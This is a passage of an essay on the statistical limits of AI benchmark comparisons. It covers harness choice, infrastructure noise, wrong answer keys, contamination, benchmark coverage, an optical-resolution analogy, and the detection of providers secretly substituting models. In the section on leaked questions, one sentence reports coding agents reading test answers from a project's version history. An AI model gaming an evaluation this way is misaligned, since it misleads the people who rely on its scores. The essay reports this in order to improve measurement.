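| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points under one harness and 2.5 under the other, partly because no score can exceed 100%. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% from a different harness would put GPT-6.2 Astra well ahead, but Fable leads by 10.9 points when both models use the same harness.

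The harness can also change how much other settings matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. With the provider adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%.

A harness shared by all models can still favor some of them. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining that reasoning and condensing the model's history. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that its model beat Claude Opus 5 with these settings. ARC Prize replied that leaving out company-specific settings kept the comparison fair. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of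 interface for Sol that lacked features Claude's interface offered.

How much of this belongs in τ depends on the claim. If the claim is that Fable does better than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness, the harness is fixed and adds nothing to τ. A claim that Fable is better at unfamiliar games covers many possible harnesses, so all the variation between them belongs in τ. ARC Prize now reports and labels the two kinds of result separately.

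A harness can also change scores greatly without changing the gap between models much. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Claude models reached 99% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.33% in the official harness to 95.35%, which left it less than 4 points behind. Both scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

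### Memory and processing power

Coding agents run programs as they work, so their scores also depend on the computer. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with six different allocations of computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference in scores between the runs with the most and least resources (p < 0.01).

With no spare memory, a brief spike in use can end a run that would have succeeded. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), increasing resources to as much as three times a task's specification mainly prevented these spurious failures. Increases beyond that made the test easier by helping agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

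Most of this effect cancels if two models run on identical machines, though an agent that tends to install large packages may still lose more points under a tight limit. The effect remains when two companies test their own models on their own machines. Suppose each company's setup is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 6-point range. Each score then has a systematic error of 6/√12 = 1.7 points, τ is 2.4 points, and the smallest detectable gap is 6.9 points, however many tasks there are. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability* recommends scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the testers document their configuration. That threshold may be too low for scores from unrelated setups.

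Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to reduce the problem. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. This version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that 20 tasks were revised and eight removed, leaving 66. With this few tasks, chance error is usually still the larger problem. For σ_D = 0.4, the minimum detectable difference for a single run of 66 tasks is 13.8 points without systematic error and 15.3 points with a systematic error of τ = 2.4 points.

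The choice of agent software also affects scores, so Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists each score under a combination of model and agent, such as a Claude model with Claude Code.

### Wrong answer keys

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In such benchmarks, instructions can demand too much, the programs that check the work can test too little, and outside software can change after release. They corrected the tasks and compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Since the agents stayed in nearly the same order, most of the damage was evidently common to all of them.

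Errors that treat both models alike can still hide a gap by shrinking it. If a marking program reverses a share f of its verdicts at random, a model with true accuracy p scores

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − 2f)p

If a fraction f of trials is wrongly graded at random, the measured gap between two models is 1 − 2f times its true size. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) reports an audit by the company Datacurve, which found about a third of trials on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro wrongly graded. If those errors were random, a true gap of 3 points would appear as 1 point, and detecting it would take at least nine times as many tasks.

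Marking errors add to τ when they favour one model's habits. If 5% of a test's questions have a wrong answer key, and model A matches the wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than model B, A gains 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point over B. Adding questions from the same writers would preserve that advantage, because the new questions would probably have similar faults.

### Leaked questions

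A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training. If its true accuracy is p and it has memorised a random share c of the answers, its score rises by c(1 − p). Memorising 5% of the answers adds 1 point to the score of a model whose true accuracy is 80%, and 2.5 points if its true accuracy is 50%.

OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs discussed earlier, had contamination and fundamental design problems and was no longer a meaningful measure of progress in software development. It at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which Datacurve later criticised. Repeated runs could in theory lower the detectable gap on SWE-bench Verified to 0.6 points for two checkpoints of one model. That figure may hold despite the contamination, because both checkpoints have seen much the same leaked material. Models from different companies were trained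 on different text, so the effects of the leaks cancel less completely when their scores are compared.

Keeping questions secret helps reduce contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports top scores only on semi-private and private tasks for this reason. But developers who test many versions against the same hidden questions can still select the version that happens to suit those questions. An agent may also find an answer during the test, as Noqta describes with coding agents that read it in a project's version history.

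### What a set of benchmarks leaves out

A perfectly marked test with no leaked questions still covers only some abilities. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Jason Wang (2026) tries to calculate how different two models could be while scoring the same on every benchmark in a set. Wang borrows from stereology, the study of what slices or projections of a solid object reveal about its shape. When a hidden object's width is measured from only a few directions, many different shapes fit the measurements.

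In this model, a set of abilities is a solid shape without dents, and a benchmark measures its width in one direction. Benchmarks often point in similar directions, so Wang calculates an effective number of dimensions:

d = k²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_k²)

Here k is the number of benchmarks, and the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of their scores. d is 1 if all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated and k if they are uncorrelated. For 12 common benchmarks and the better half of 295 open models, d was 4.8.

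The greatest possible difference, within the directions that the benchmarks cover, between two models whose scores agree on m benchmarks is

ε + C R m^(−1/(d − 1))

R is the radius within which all the models lie, ε is the measurement error, and C is a factor that changes slowly with m. More questions reduce only part of ε. The second term shrinks only with more benchmarks, and it shrinks slowly. If d is 5, halving it takes 16 times as many benchmarks. In directions that no benchmark covers, the scores set no limit.

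The theory assumes that abilities form a symmetric convex set and that each score changes roughly in proportion to ability. Wang's own checks show that the second assumption fits less well for the better models, which are harder to rank because they are closer together.

Wang's numerical results do not support the strength of his conclusions. For three leaderboards, he calculates that models closer together than 21.2, 27.6 and 16.1 standard units cannot be ranked. But the spheres have radii of 5.05, 7.30 and 4.30, so two points inside the same sphere can be at most 14.6 units apart. Taken literally, his figures would make even the best and worst models impossible to rank. The error seems to lie in the angles between benchmarks. By the paper's definition, these cannot exceed 1.57 radians (90 degrees), but it lists values from 1.88 to 2.10. Wang's claim that the ranking threshold is 52 to 127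 times as large as the statistical noise depends on the same figures.

A simpler test in the paper is more convincing. Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, and repeated this 500 times. In 92% of the splits, different models ranked first on the two sets, and on average 2.83 of the top five models changed. The top two models were only 0.07 standard units apart, so this is good evidence against naming a winner among nearly equal models, but it does not cast doubt on wide gaps. Wang sensibly suggests reporting groups of models instead of exact ranks, and his method divides the top 20 into two groups of ten.

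Wang also proposes choosing benchmarks that cover as many directions as possible. Seven of the 12 benchmarks, chosen this way, accounted for 90% of the variation in the full set. However, they preserved the models' order no better than seven chosen at random, and the method cannot find abilities that all 12 miss.

The error from benchmark coverage can be included in τ without any geometry. Suppose the gap between two models varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. For an index that averages nine benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks then contributes 4/√9 ≈ 1.3 points to τ. If the claim is about general ability, the index cannot reliably detect a gap under 3.7 points, however many questions each benchmark has.

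### Does the score measure the ability?

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic objection that popular benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning strong evidence that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A diligent scholar and a sheet of correct answers would both score 100% on an exam, but the sheet has no knowledge. To show that a test measures reasoning, its designers would have to show that nothing could pass it without reasoning, which may be impossible.

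Saxon and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist. They think it unlikely that general benchmarks could have predicted this failure. The airline could have tested for it directly by having another model play difficult customers and checking the chatbot's replies against company policy. Saxon and colleagues want more tests of this kind, built around a specific use and with new cases generated each time.

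They concede that a benchmark score often predicts performance on similar tests of the same task. Other evidence suggests that rankings carry over somewhat further. Wang compared rankings from accuracy benchmarks, human votes and AI judges, and found an average rank correlation of 0.75. He takes this as a sign that all three methods have the same blind spot. It could equally mean that they all detect a real general ability, and the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's own test, ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize does not call the model generally intelligent, because the test's games have fixed rules and a narrow scope.

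A high rank correlation is only weak evidence that close pairs kept their order. If every agent in a table of 19 swapped places with its neighbour, leaving one unmoved, the rank correlation would still be 0.984. The correlation of 0.958 after the Terminal-Bench corrections is therefore compatible with many swaps between neighbours. With a correlation of 0.75 among 20 models, a typical model moves about four places.

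The effect on a single pair can be calculated if scores and ability both follow normal curves. Let r be the correlation between them across models, and let g be the gap between two scores, in standard deviations of the models' scores. The probability that the higher scorer really has more of the ability is

Φ(r g/√(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x standard deviations.

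| Gap in scores | r = 0.95 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 59% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 66% |
| 1 | 98% | 79% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Saxon and colleagues are right to doubt that a small lead on a mathematics test means better reasoning, even if the lead is statistically certain. A wide lead is still strong evidence if the test correlates well with the ability it is meant to measure, whether or not the test meets the strict standard of validity.

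### Estimating τ

To estimate the harness's contribution, an evaluator can run both models on the same questions in several harnesses, calculate the gap in each, and take the standard deviation of those gaps. This slightly overestimates τ because the gaps also contain prediction noise, which the evaluator can measure with repeated runs and subtract. Averaging the gap over H similar harnesses reduces this part of τ by a factor of √H.

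Estimates of τ, the spread in scores across harnesses, are rough when only a few harnesses are tested. With five, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With two, the upper end is about 32 times the estimate, so the two ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon show that the harness matters but are too few to give a usable value of τ.

Answer keys are easier to check because, on a multiple-choice test, correcting a key changes the gap only if the two models gave different answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, models A and B were both marked right on 720, so reviewers can skip those. They need to check the 160 that only one model got right, and any of the other 120 on which both models were marked wrong for different answers. Reviewers should not know which model gave which answer.

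To check for leaked questions, the evaluator can write new questions of the same kind and compare the gap between the models on the old and new sets. A change in the gap suggests that one model benefited more from the old set, while a drop in both scores may only mean that the new questions are harder. Because the comparison includes the chance error of two tests, its standard error with N questions in each set is σ_D √(2/N). Detecting an unfair advantage of 3 points therefore takes about 2,800 questions in each set, and detecting an advantage of 1 point takes about 25,000. Few evaluators can write that many, so a small advantage from leaked questions will usually remain part of τ.

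If the sources of error are independent, the squares of their contributions add. Contributions of 1 point from the harness, 0.5 from the answer key and 1 from leaks give τ = √(1 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.5 points, so the smallest detectable gap is 4.2 points. Averaging over four harnesses would lower that gap to 3.4 points, while a perfect answer key would lower it only to 4.0.

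## How far the optical model carries over

The Rayleigh criterion and the minimum detectable difference have formulas of the same form:

Rayleigh separation = 1.22 λ/D

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 σ_D/√N

In the first formula, D is the telescope's aperture, and in the second, the subscript D in σ_D is the difference between two models' scores on one question.

| Telescope | Benchmark | What they have in common |
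|---|---|---|
| Angle between two stars | Capability gap | The observer wants to resolve it |
| Aperture, D | Square root of the number of questions, √N | Doubling either halves the limit |
| Area of the aperture | Number of questions, N | Quadrupling either halves the limit |
| Wavelength, λ | Spread of the question-by-question differences, σ_D | Halving either halves the limit |
| 1.22 | 2.80 | Each depends on where people chose to put the threshold |

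Quadrupling a telescope's area by doubling its diameter from 100 to 200 millimetres halves its Rayleigh separation in green light, from 1.38 arcseconds to 0.69. Quadrupling the number of test questions from 1,000 to 4,000 also halves the minimum detectable difference, from 3.5 points to 1.8 for two models with σ_D = 0.4.

The optical and statistical constants both depend on conventions. For a round lens, the first dark ring falls at 1.22 λ/D, but Rayleigh chose to use that ring as the threshold. Sparrow chose a different criterion, which gives 0.95 λ/D. The factor of 2.80 likewise depends on choosing a 5% significance level and 80% power.

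Both rules describe an instrument's general resolving power, but whether a particular pair can be told apart depends on the data. Aitken identified double stars at about half his telescope's Rayleigh separation. In the earlier example, the 3-point difference between models A and B was statistically significant, although the test's minimum detectable difference was 3.5 points.

The match between λ and σ_D is looser, because σ_D depends on which two models are compared, while λ is the same for every pair of stars. A benchmark therefore has a different limit for each kind of pair. On MMLU-Pro, the limit was 0.17 points for two versions of one model and 1.3 points for two less similar models.

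Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although writers on AI evaluation often borrow from optics more loosely. Saxon and colleagues liken today's testing to astronomy in Galileo's time, when scientists built their own telescopes, and want specialists to take over test design. Jason Wang compares a benchmark score to an X-ray, which flattens a solid body. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) defines a benchmark's "micro-resolution" as the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst. That threshold does not depend on the number of questions, so a 100-question test and a 10,000-question test with the same scores would have the same micro-resolution. Kotawala's resolution ratio accounts for the number of questions, but it comes from hypothesis testing, not optics.

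### Fixed blur and chance error

Diffraction blurs a star into the same disk in every photograph taken through the same telescope, so an astronomer can record the disk's shape and allow for it. The measured gap between two models, however, varies with each new set of 1,000 questions, and σ_D/√N is the typical size of that variation. Its optical counterpart is shot noise, so N resembles the number of photons as well as the area of the lens.

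Doubling the aperture narrows the blur and collects more photons, which together cut the error in a single star's measured position to a quarter. Quadrupling the number of questions leaves σ_D unchanged, so it only halves the error in the measured gap. To reduce σ_D, an evaluator has to do something else, such as average repeated answers.

The evaluator also knows which model gave each answer. An astronomer looking at a close double star can't tell which star each photon came from, because the light from both arrives together. A benchmark is more like a microscope that locates two molecules one at a time, with an error that doesn't depend on the distance between them.

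An ordinary benchmark has no Rayleigh limit, because there is no particular gap at which two models merge. Its standard error is σ_D/√N, so precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, N. Detecting a 5-point gap takes four times as many questions as detecting a 10-point gap, and the same factor applies in going from 1 point to 0.5. With an ordinary camera and unlabelled photons, by contrast, each halving of the separation takes 16 times as much light once the two blurs overlap heavily.

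### Two models behind one service

A closer counterpart to the double star is a service that doesn't disclose which model produced each answer. A company that sells access to a model through an API could send some requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The customer would have to decide from unlabelled answers whether one model or two produced them.

If the service chooses a model at random for each request, a record of right and wrong answers cannot show whether it uses one model or two. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time, the other 40%, and each gets half the requests. Every answer then has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, as if a single model scored 50%. Repeating a question does not help, because the service chooses again each time. If one model is right on that question 90% of the time and the other 10%, the results still look like those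 of a single model that is right half the time.

Photons carry more information than right-or-wrong answers because they can land anywhere across an image, and two sources spread them more widely than one. A right-or-wrong answer has only two possible values, and its variance, p(1 − p), depends only on the average p. A second model therefore cannot add any spread if the average stays the same.

A second model does add spread to the scores if the service sends runs of consecutive requests to the same model. Similarly, in the Claude fault described earlier, follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. To detect this, the evaluator can divide the answers into blocks, one for each run, and check whether the block scores vary more than expected by chance. The derivation of the detectable gap is not taken from a published source, but it uses only textbook formulas.

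Let each block contain m answers to randomly chosen questions. If a single model with accuracy p answers everything, the variance of the block scores is

v = p(1 − p)/m

Now suppose that two models, with accuracies p + δ/2 and p − δ/2, each answer half the blocks. The expected score of every block is then δ/2 above or below p, which adds about δ²/4 to the variance. An estimate of v from B blocks has a standard error of about v√(2/B). A second model can only increase the variance, so a one-sided test is enough, and the multiplier for a 5% significance level and 80% power is 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49. The test detects the second model reliably when

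δ²/4 = 2.49 v√(2/B)

Solving for δ gives

δ = 2√(2.49 v) × (2/B)^(1/4)

For 100 blocks of 100 answers at 50% accuracy, v is 0.25/100 = 0.0025 and √(2/B) is 0.141. The extra variance has to reach 0.00088, so δ is 5.9 points. Block scores vary a little more when there really are two models, which raises δ to slightly over 6 points. With labels, the evaluator would compare 5,000 answers from each model. The standard error of the gap would be 1 point, and the same one-sided test would detect a gap of about 2.5 points.

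| Blocks of 100 answers | Detectable gap without labels | Detectable gap with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.0 | 0.62 |
| 25,600 | 1.5 | 0.16 |

Using sixteen times as many blocks halves the detectable gap without labels and quarters it with labels. The result without labels follows the same fourth-root law as a camera distinguishing two stars. If v is the variance of the blur and B is the number of photons, the formula for δ is the camera formula for a blur shaped like a normal curve.

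In this case the optical model fits almost completely. Each block acts as one photon, and the spread of the block scores acts as the blur. Longer blocks act as a wider aperture, since making each block four times as long halves the spread. Sparrow's limit corresponds to a gap of two standard deviations, or 10 points for blocks of 100, and a chart of the block scores shows two peaks only if the gap is larger. An evaluator can detect a second model at gaps well below that limit, just as Aitken could detect a second star when the two images merged into one elongated shape.

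The camera's main weakness is that a misjudged blur can look like a second star, and the blocks have a similar one. With 25,600 blocks, the test has to detect an increase of only about 2% in the variance. A single model's scores could easily vary that much more if the evaluator filled some blocks with easy questions and others with hard ones.

### How auditors detect a substitute

Auditors usually know which model a provider claims to offer, so they can compare the service with that model instead of looking for two unknown ones. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the output of a service that mixes two models as

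P_mixed = p × P_claimed + (1 − p) × P_substitute

where p is the share of requests that go to the claimed model. If 10% of requests go to a model that scores 10 points lower, the average score falls by only 1 point. Detecting that drop at around 50% accuracy would take about 15,500 answers, even if the auditor knew the claimed model's true score exactly.

Compressed copies of a model are harder to detect from their scores. Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% on MMLU for Llama 3 70B and 77.84% for a version stored at lower precision. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

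An answer's text contains far more evidence than its score. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed comparing samples of a service's text with samples from the model it claims to run. Cai and colleagues tried this test on services that sent some requests to a compressed copy of the model. When 20% of requests went to the copy, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

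*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines each response separately, using a copy of the claimed model to calculate how improbable the response's words are. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the whole batch of responses, so the method first fits one temperature to the batch. It then counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable, and raises an alarm if there are more than any normal settings would explain.

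With 200 requests, this method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The mixtures were artificial, but the substitute's answers came from real services. On 26 services that appeared not to be substituting, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

The exception was Qwen3.6-27B passed off as its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. When the older model's answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, the audit detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the older model. The method also needs a copy of the claimed model, so outsiders cannot use it on models that developers keep private.

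When the method works, the wording partly restores the missing labels. Astronomers can use a difference in colour between two stars in a similar way, since a filter that dims one star more than the other helps to show which light came from which. Both clues are weakest when the two sources are most alike, as with stars of the same colour or successive releases of one model.

### Unequal pairs and unsteady air

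Rayleigh's rule assumes two equally bright stars, and the benchmark counterpart is an equal number of answers from each model. A shared test provides this automatically. If the models answer separate questions and one supplies a share w of the answers, the detectable gap grows by a factor of

1/√(4w(1 − w))

The factor is 1.67 when one model supplies a tenth of the answers. Without labels, the extra variance between blocks is w(1 − w)δ², which gives the same factor. The detectable gap in the 100-block example therefore rises from about 6 points to 10.

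Unequal brightness is a much worse problem for an astronomer at the eyepiece than unequal amounts of data are for an evaluator with labelled answers. The brighter star's glare can hide its companion, whereas extra data from one model can't hide the other. Chen and Moitra's work on locating many sources by computer is a closer match. Their method needs more photons when the faintest source is fainter, much as an auditor needs more requests to detect a substitute model that answers fewer of them.

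Unsteady air is more like random marking errors than systematic error. The blur is much the same for two close stars, and an astronomer who measures it can still improve the result by collecting more photons. Random marking errors shrink the gap between two models by a known factor, and more questions can make up for it. Unsteady air does resemble systematic error in limiting the benefit of a larger instrument, and the formulas are similar, since the squares of two widths add up in one and the squares of two errors in the other.

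A harness that favours one model shifts the measured gap in one direction, and the shift cannot be detected from the answers. The better optical counterpart is an error in the assumed shape of the blur. Collecting more photons does not correct that error, just as adding questions does not correct the harness's bias.

### Better measurement and better scoring

Sorting light by its shape extracts more information from the same photons than a camera does, so the smallest resolvable separation falls with the square root of the photon count instead of the fourth root. Better scoring can also extract more information from the same answers, as probability scores did for Heineman and colleagues. But with labelled answers, the standard error still falls with the square root of N, so better scoring lowers the smallest detectable gap without changing how it scales with N.

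Light sorting also measures the same angle as the camera, but a new scoring rule can measure something different from the old one. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) compared a small language model with a version given extra training, using 421 Python programming problems and 128 attempts at each. About two-thirds of the answers from the version with extra training were not valid Python, usually because of a stray bracket.

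| Scoring rule | Original model | Trained version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI judge approves at least one of 128 attempts | 97.15% | 96.44% | 0.71 points |
| At least one of 128 attempts passes when run | 44.18% | 28.27% | 15.91 |
| Share of all answers that are valid Python | 99.60% | 33.10% | 66.50 |

All three gaps come from the same answers. A customer who can run every attempt and keep one that works needs the second gap, while the third is more useful to a customer who uses the first answer. Adding problems would make the judge's 0.71-point gap more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the other two.

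Scoring in general also has no counterpart to the quantum limit on measuring a separation, partly because evaluators have not agreed on a single quantity to estimate.

### One angle and many abilities

Any sufficiently good telescope should measure the same angle between two stars, but the gap between two models can vary by ability. Suppose model A scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in law, while model B scores 60% and 80%. On a test with equal numbers of questions in each subject, both score 70%. On a test with three mathematics questions for every law question, A scores 75% and B 65%. Longer tests with the same mixes would measure each gap more precisely, but the two gaps would still differ.

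Real models with similar totals differ in this way, though usually less neatly. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models that scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro and found that any two gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions. In some of these cases both answers were wrong, so the percentages overstate how much the models' strengths differ. A wider range of tests evidently reveals more ways for models to differ. Jason Wang calculated about seven effective dimensions for 31 benchmarks and 49 leading models, compared with fewer than five for the 12 older benchmarks discussed earlier.

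One star may lie far behind the other, and the angle between them doesn't show that distance. A total score similarly hides differences across several abilities. But everyone who measures a double star from Earth has the same line of sight, while benchmark designers choose their own mix of questions, and that choice can change which model leads.

One remedy is to report a separate gap for each ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives each of 15 models a profile of abilities instead of a single score. Each ability is measured as the level of demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The minimum detectable difference then applies to each ability separately, and N is the number of questions that test that ability.

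### A Dawes limit for benchmarks

The 2.80 formula is theoretical, like Rayleigh's. Dawes instead tried many apertures on double stars whose separations he thought he knew. A benchmark developer could similarly try tests of different lengths on pairs of models whose gap is known, and see which pairs each test ranks correctly.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) did something very close to this in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, using small subsets that stand in for a whole benchmark. They treated the gap between each pair of models on the full set of questions as the known separation. They sorted the pairs by that gap, in steps of half a point, and counted how often a subset put the two models in the right order. The limit was the smallest gap at which subsets did so at least 80% of the time. They repeated this 50 times with different questions and models.

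For BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, subsets chosen with the tinyBenchmarks method had limits of 16 points with 10 questions, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000. Dawes summarised his results in one constant, the separation multiplied by the aperture. Multiplying each limit by the square root of its number of questions gives 51, 40 and 32, so a single constant of about 40 would be right to within roughly 30%.

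The decline from 51 to 32 probably has two causes. Models often tie on 10 questions, and Yauney and colleagues count a tie as a failure. The 1,000-question subsets also made up about a third of the pool that supplied the "known" gap, so the subset and pool results were bound to agree more often.

Their rule is more lenient than the minimum detectable difference because it requires only the right order, not a significant result. In theory, a test puts two models in the right order 80% of the time when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, but the gap must be 2.80 standard errors for the test to find a significant difference that often. A limit of 4 points with 100 questions under their rule therefore corresponds to about 13 points for a significant difference. The choice between these rules matters far more than the choice between Rayleigh and Dawes. The lenient rule also has no false-alarm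 rate, because it always ranks one model above the other.

Other researchers have tried benchmarks on models whose ranking was already known. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding tests from the company's own software. The system accepts a test only if every model in a stronger tier beats every model in a weaker tier by at least 5 points and all the scores are between 10% and 85%. Otherwise an AI agent revises the test, usually by changing how its tasks are selected.

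They also checked for false alarms, which Dawes and Sparrow did not report. When they shuffled the results so that no model was better, a test passed on at most 0.22% of single attempts and at most 1.4% of series of five attempts. Tests with deliberately broken grading also failed. But on a rerun with only 52 tasks, the real grading met the 5-point margin for three of five pairs, so a sound test can fail because it has too few tasks.

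The system is given the order of the models but not the size of the gaps, and it revises each test until the results show that order. A fairer trial used new tasks and models that had played no part in the revisions. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a significant difference in the expected direction. Shahidi and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.7. High effort scored 6.2 points above low effort, but extra-high effort brought no further gain, so raising the effort does not always make a model stronger.

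Successive checkpoints of one model provide another graded series. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used checkpoints to check ten Hindi benchmarks and found that scores on most of them rose fairly consistently with training. Models of different sizes can also serve as a graded series, though the score gap between them depends on the test. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both score 95.98% on GSM8K, but the larger model leads by 6.9 points on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

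An evaluator can also create a difference deliberately. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a model given a little extra training on problems at a difficulty level that three mathematics contests barely covered. None of the original contests detected the improvement, but all three did after the researchers added one question at that level. There were only three cases, and the added question targeted exactly what the training had improved, so the result is weak evidence about sensitivity to other gains.

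Fetanat added an extra bracket to a controlled share of a model's answers, from about 10% to 60%. This lowered the share of valid answers to between 89.3% and 39.9%, but the AI judge's score moved by at most 0.24 points. The score counted a problem as solved if the judge approved any of 32 attempts, and the judge often approved invalid code. No number of extra problems would have made the score good at detecting this damage.

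An evaluator can run a more controlled experiment by mixing the recorded answers of two models to set the size of the gap, much as Sparrow chose the separation of his artificial spectral lines. If model B scores 10 points lower than model A, replacing a random tenth of A's answers with B's creates a model that scores 1 point lower on average. The evaluator would then draw several hundred random tests of a chosen length, apply the planned statistical rule to each, and record how often it detected the difference. With 400 tests, the estimated detection rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the true rate were 80%. Comparing two separate runs of A in the same way would give the false-alarm rate.

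However, mixed models are easier to tell apart than most natural pairs. Suppose that A and B disagree on 20% of the questions and their answers do not vary between runs. A and the mixed model then disagree on only 2%, and about 1,570 questions are enough to detect the 1-point gap. Detecting the same gap between two independently trained models that disagree on 16% of the questions would take about 12,600. A limit from mixed models would therefore apply to small changes in one model, but not to comparisons between different models on a leaderboard.

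For rival models, the evaluator needs real pairs and a much longer test to establish the gaps between them. Measuring a gap with a standard error of 0.25 points takes 25,600 questions when σ_D is 0.4, more than twice the length of MMLU-Pro. Kotawala resampled three real pairs and avoided the need for a longer test by treating the full benchmark's result as the truth, as Yauney and colleagues did.
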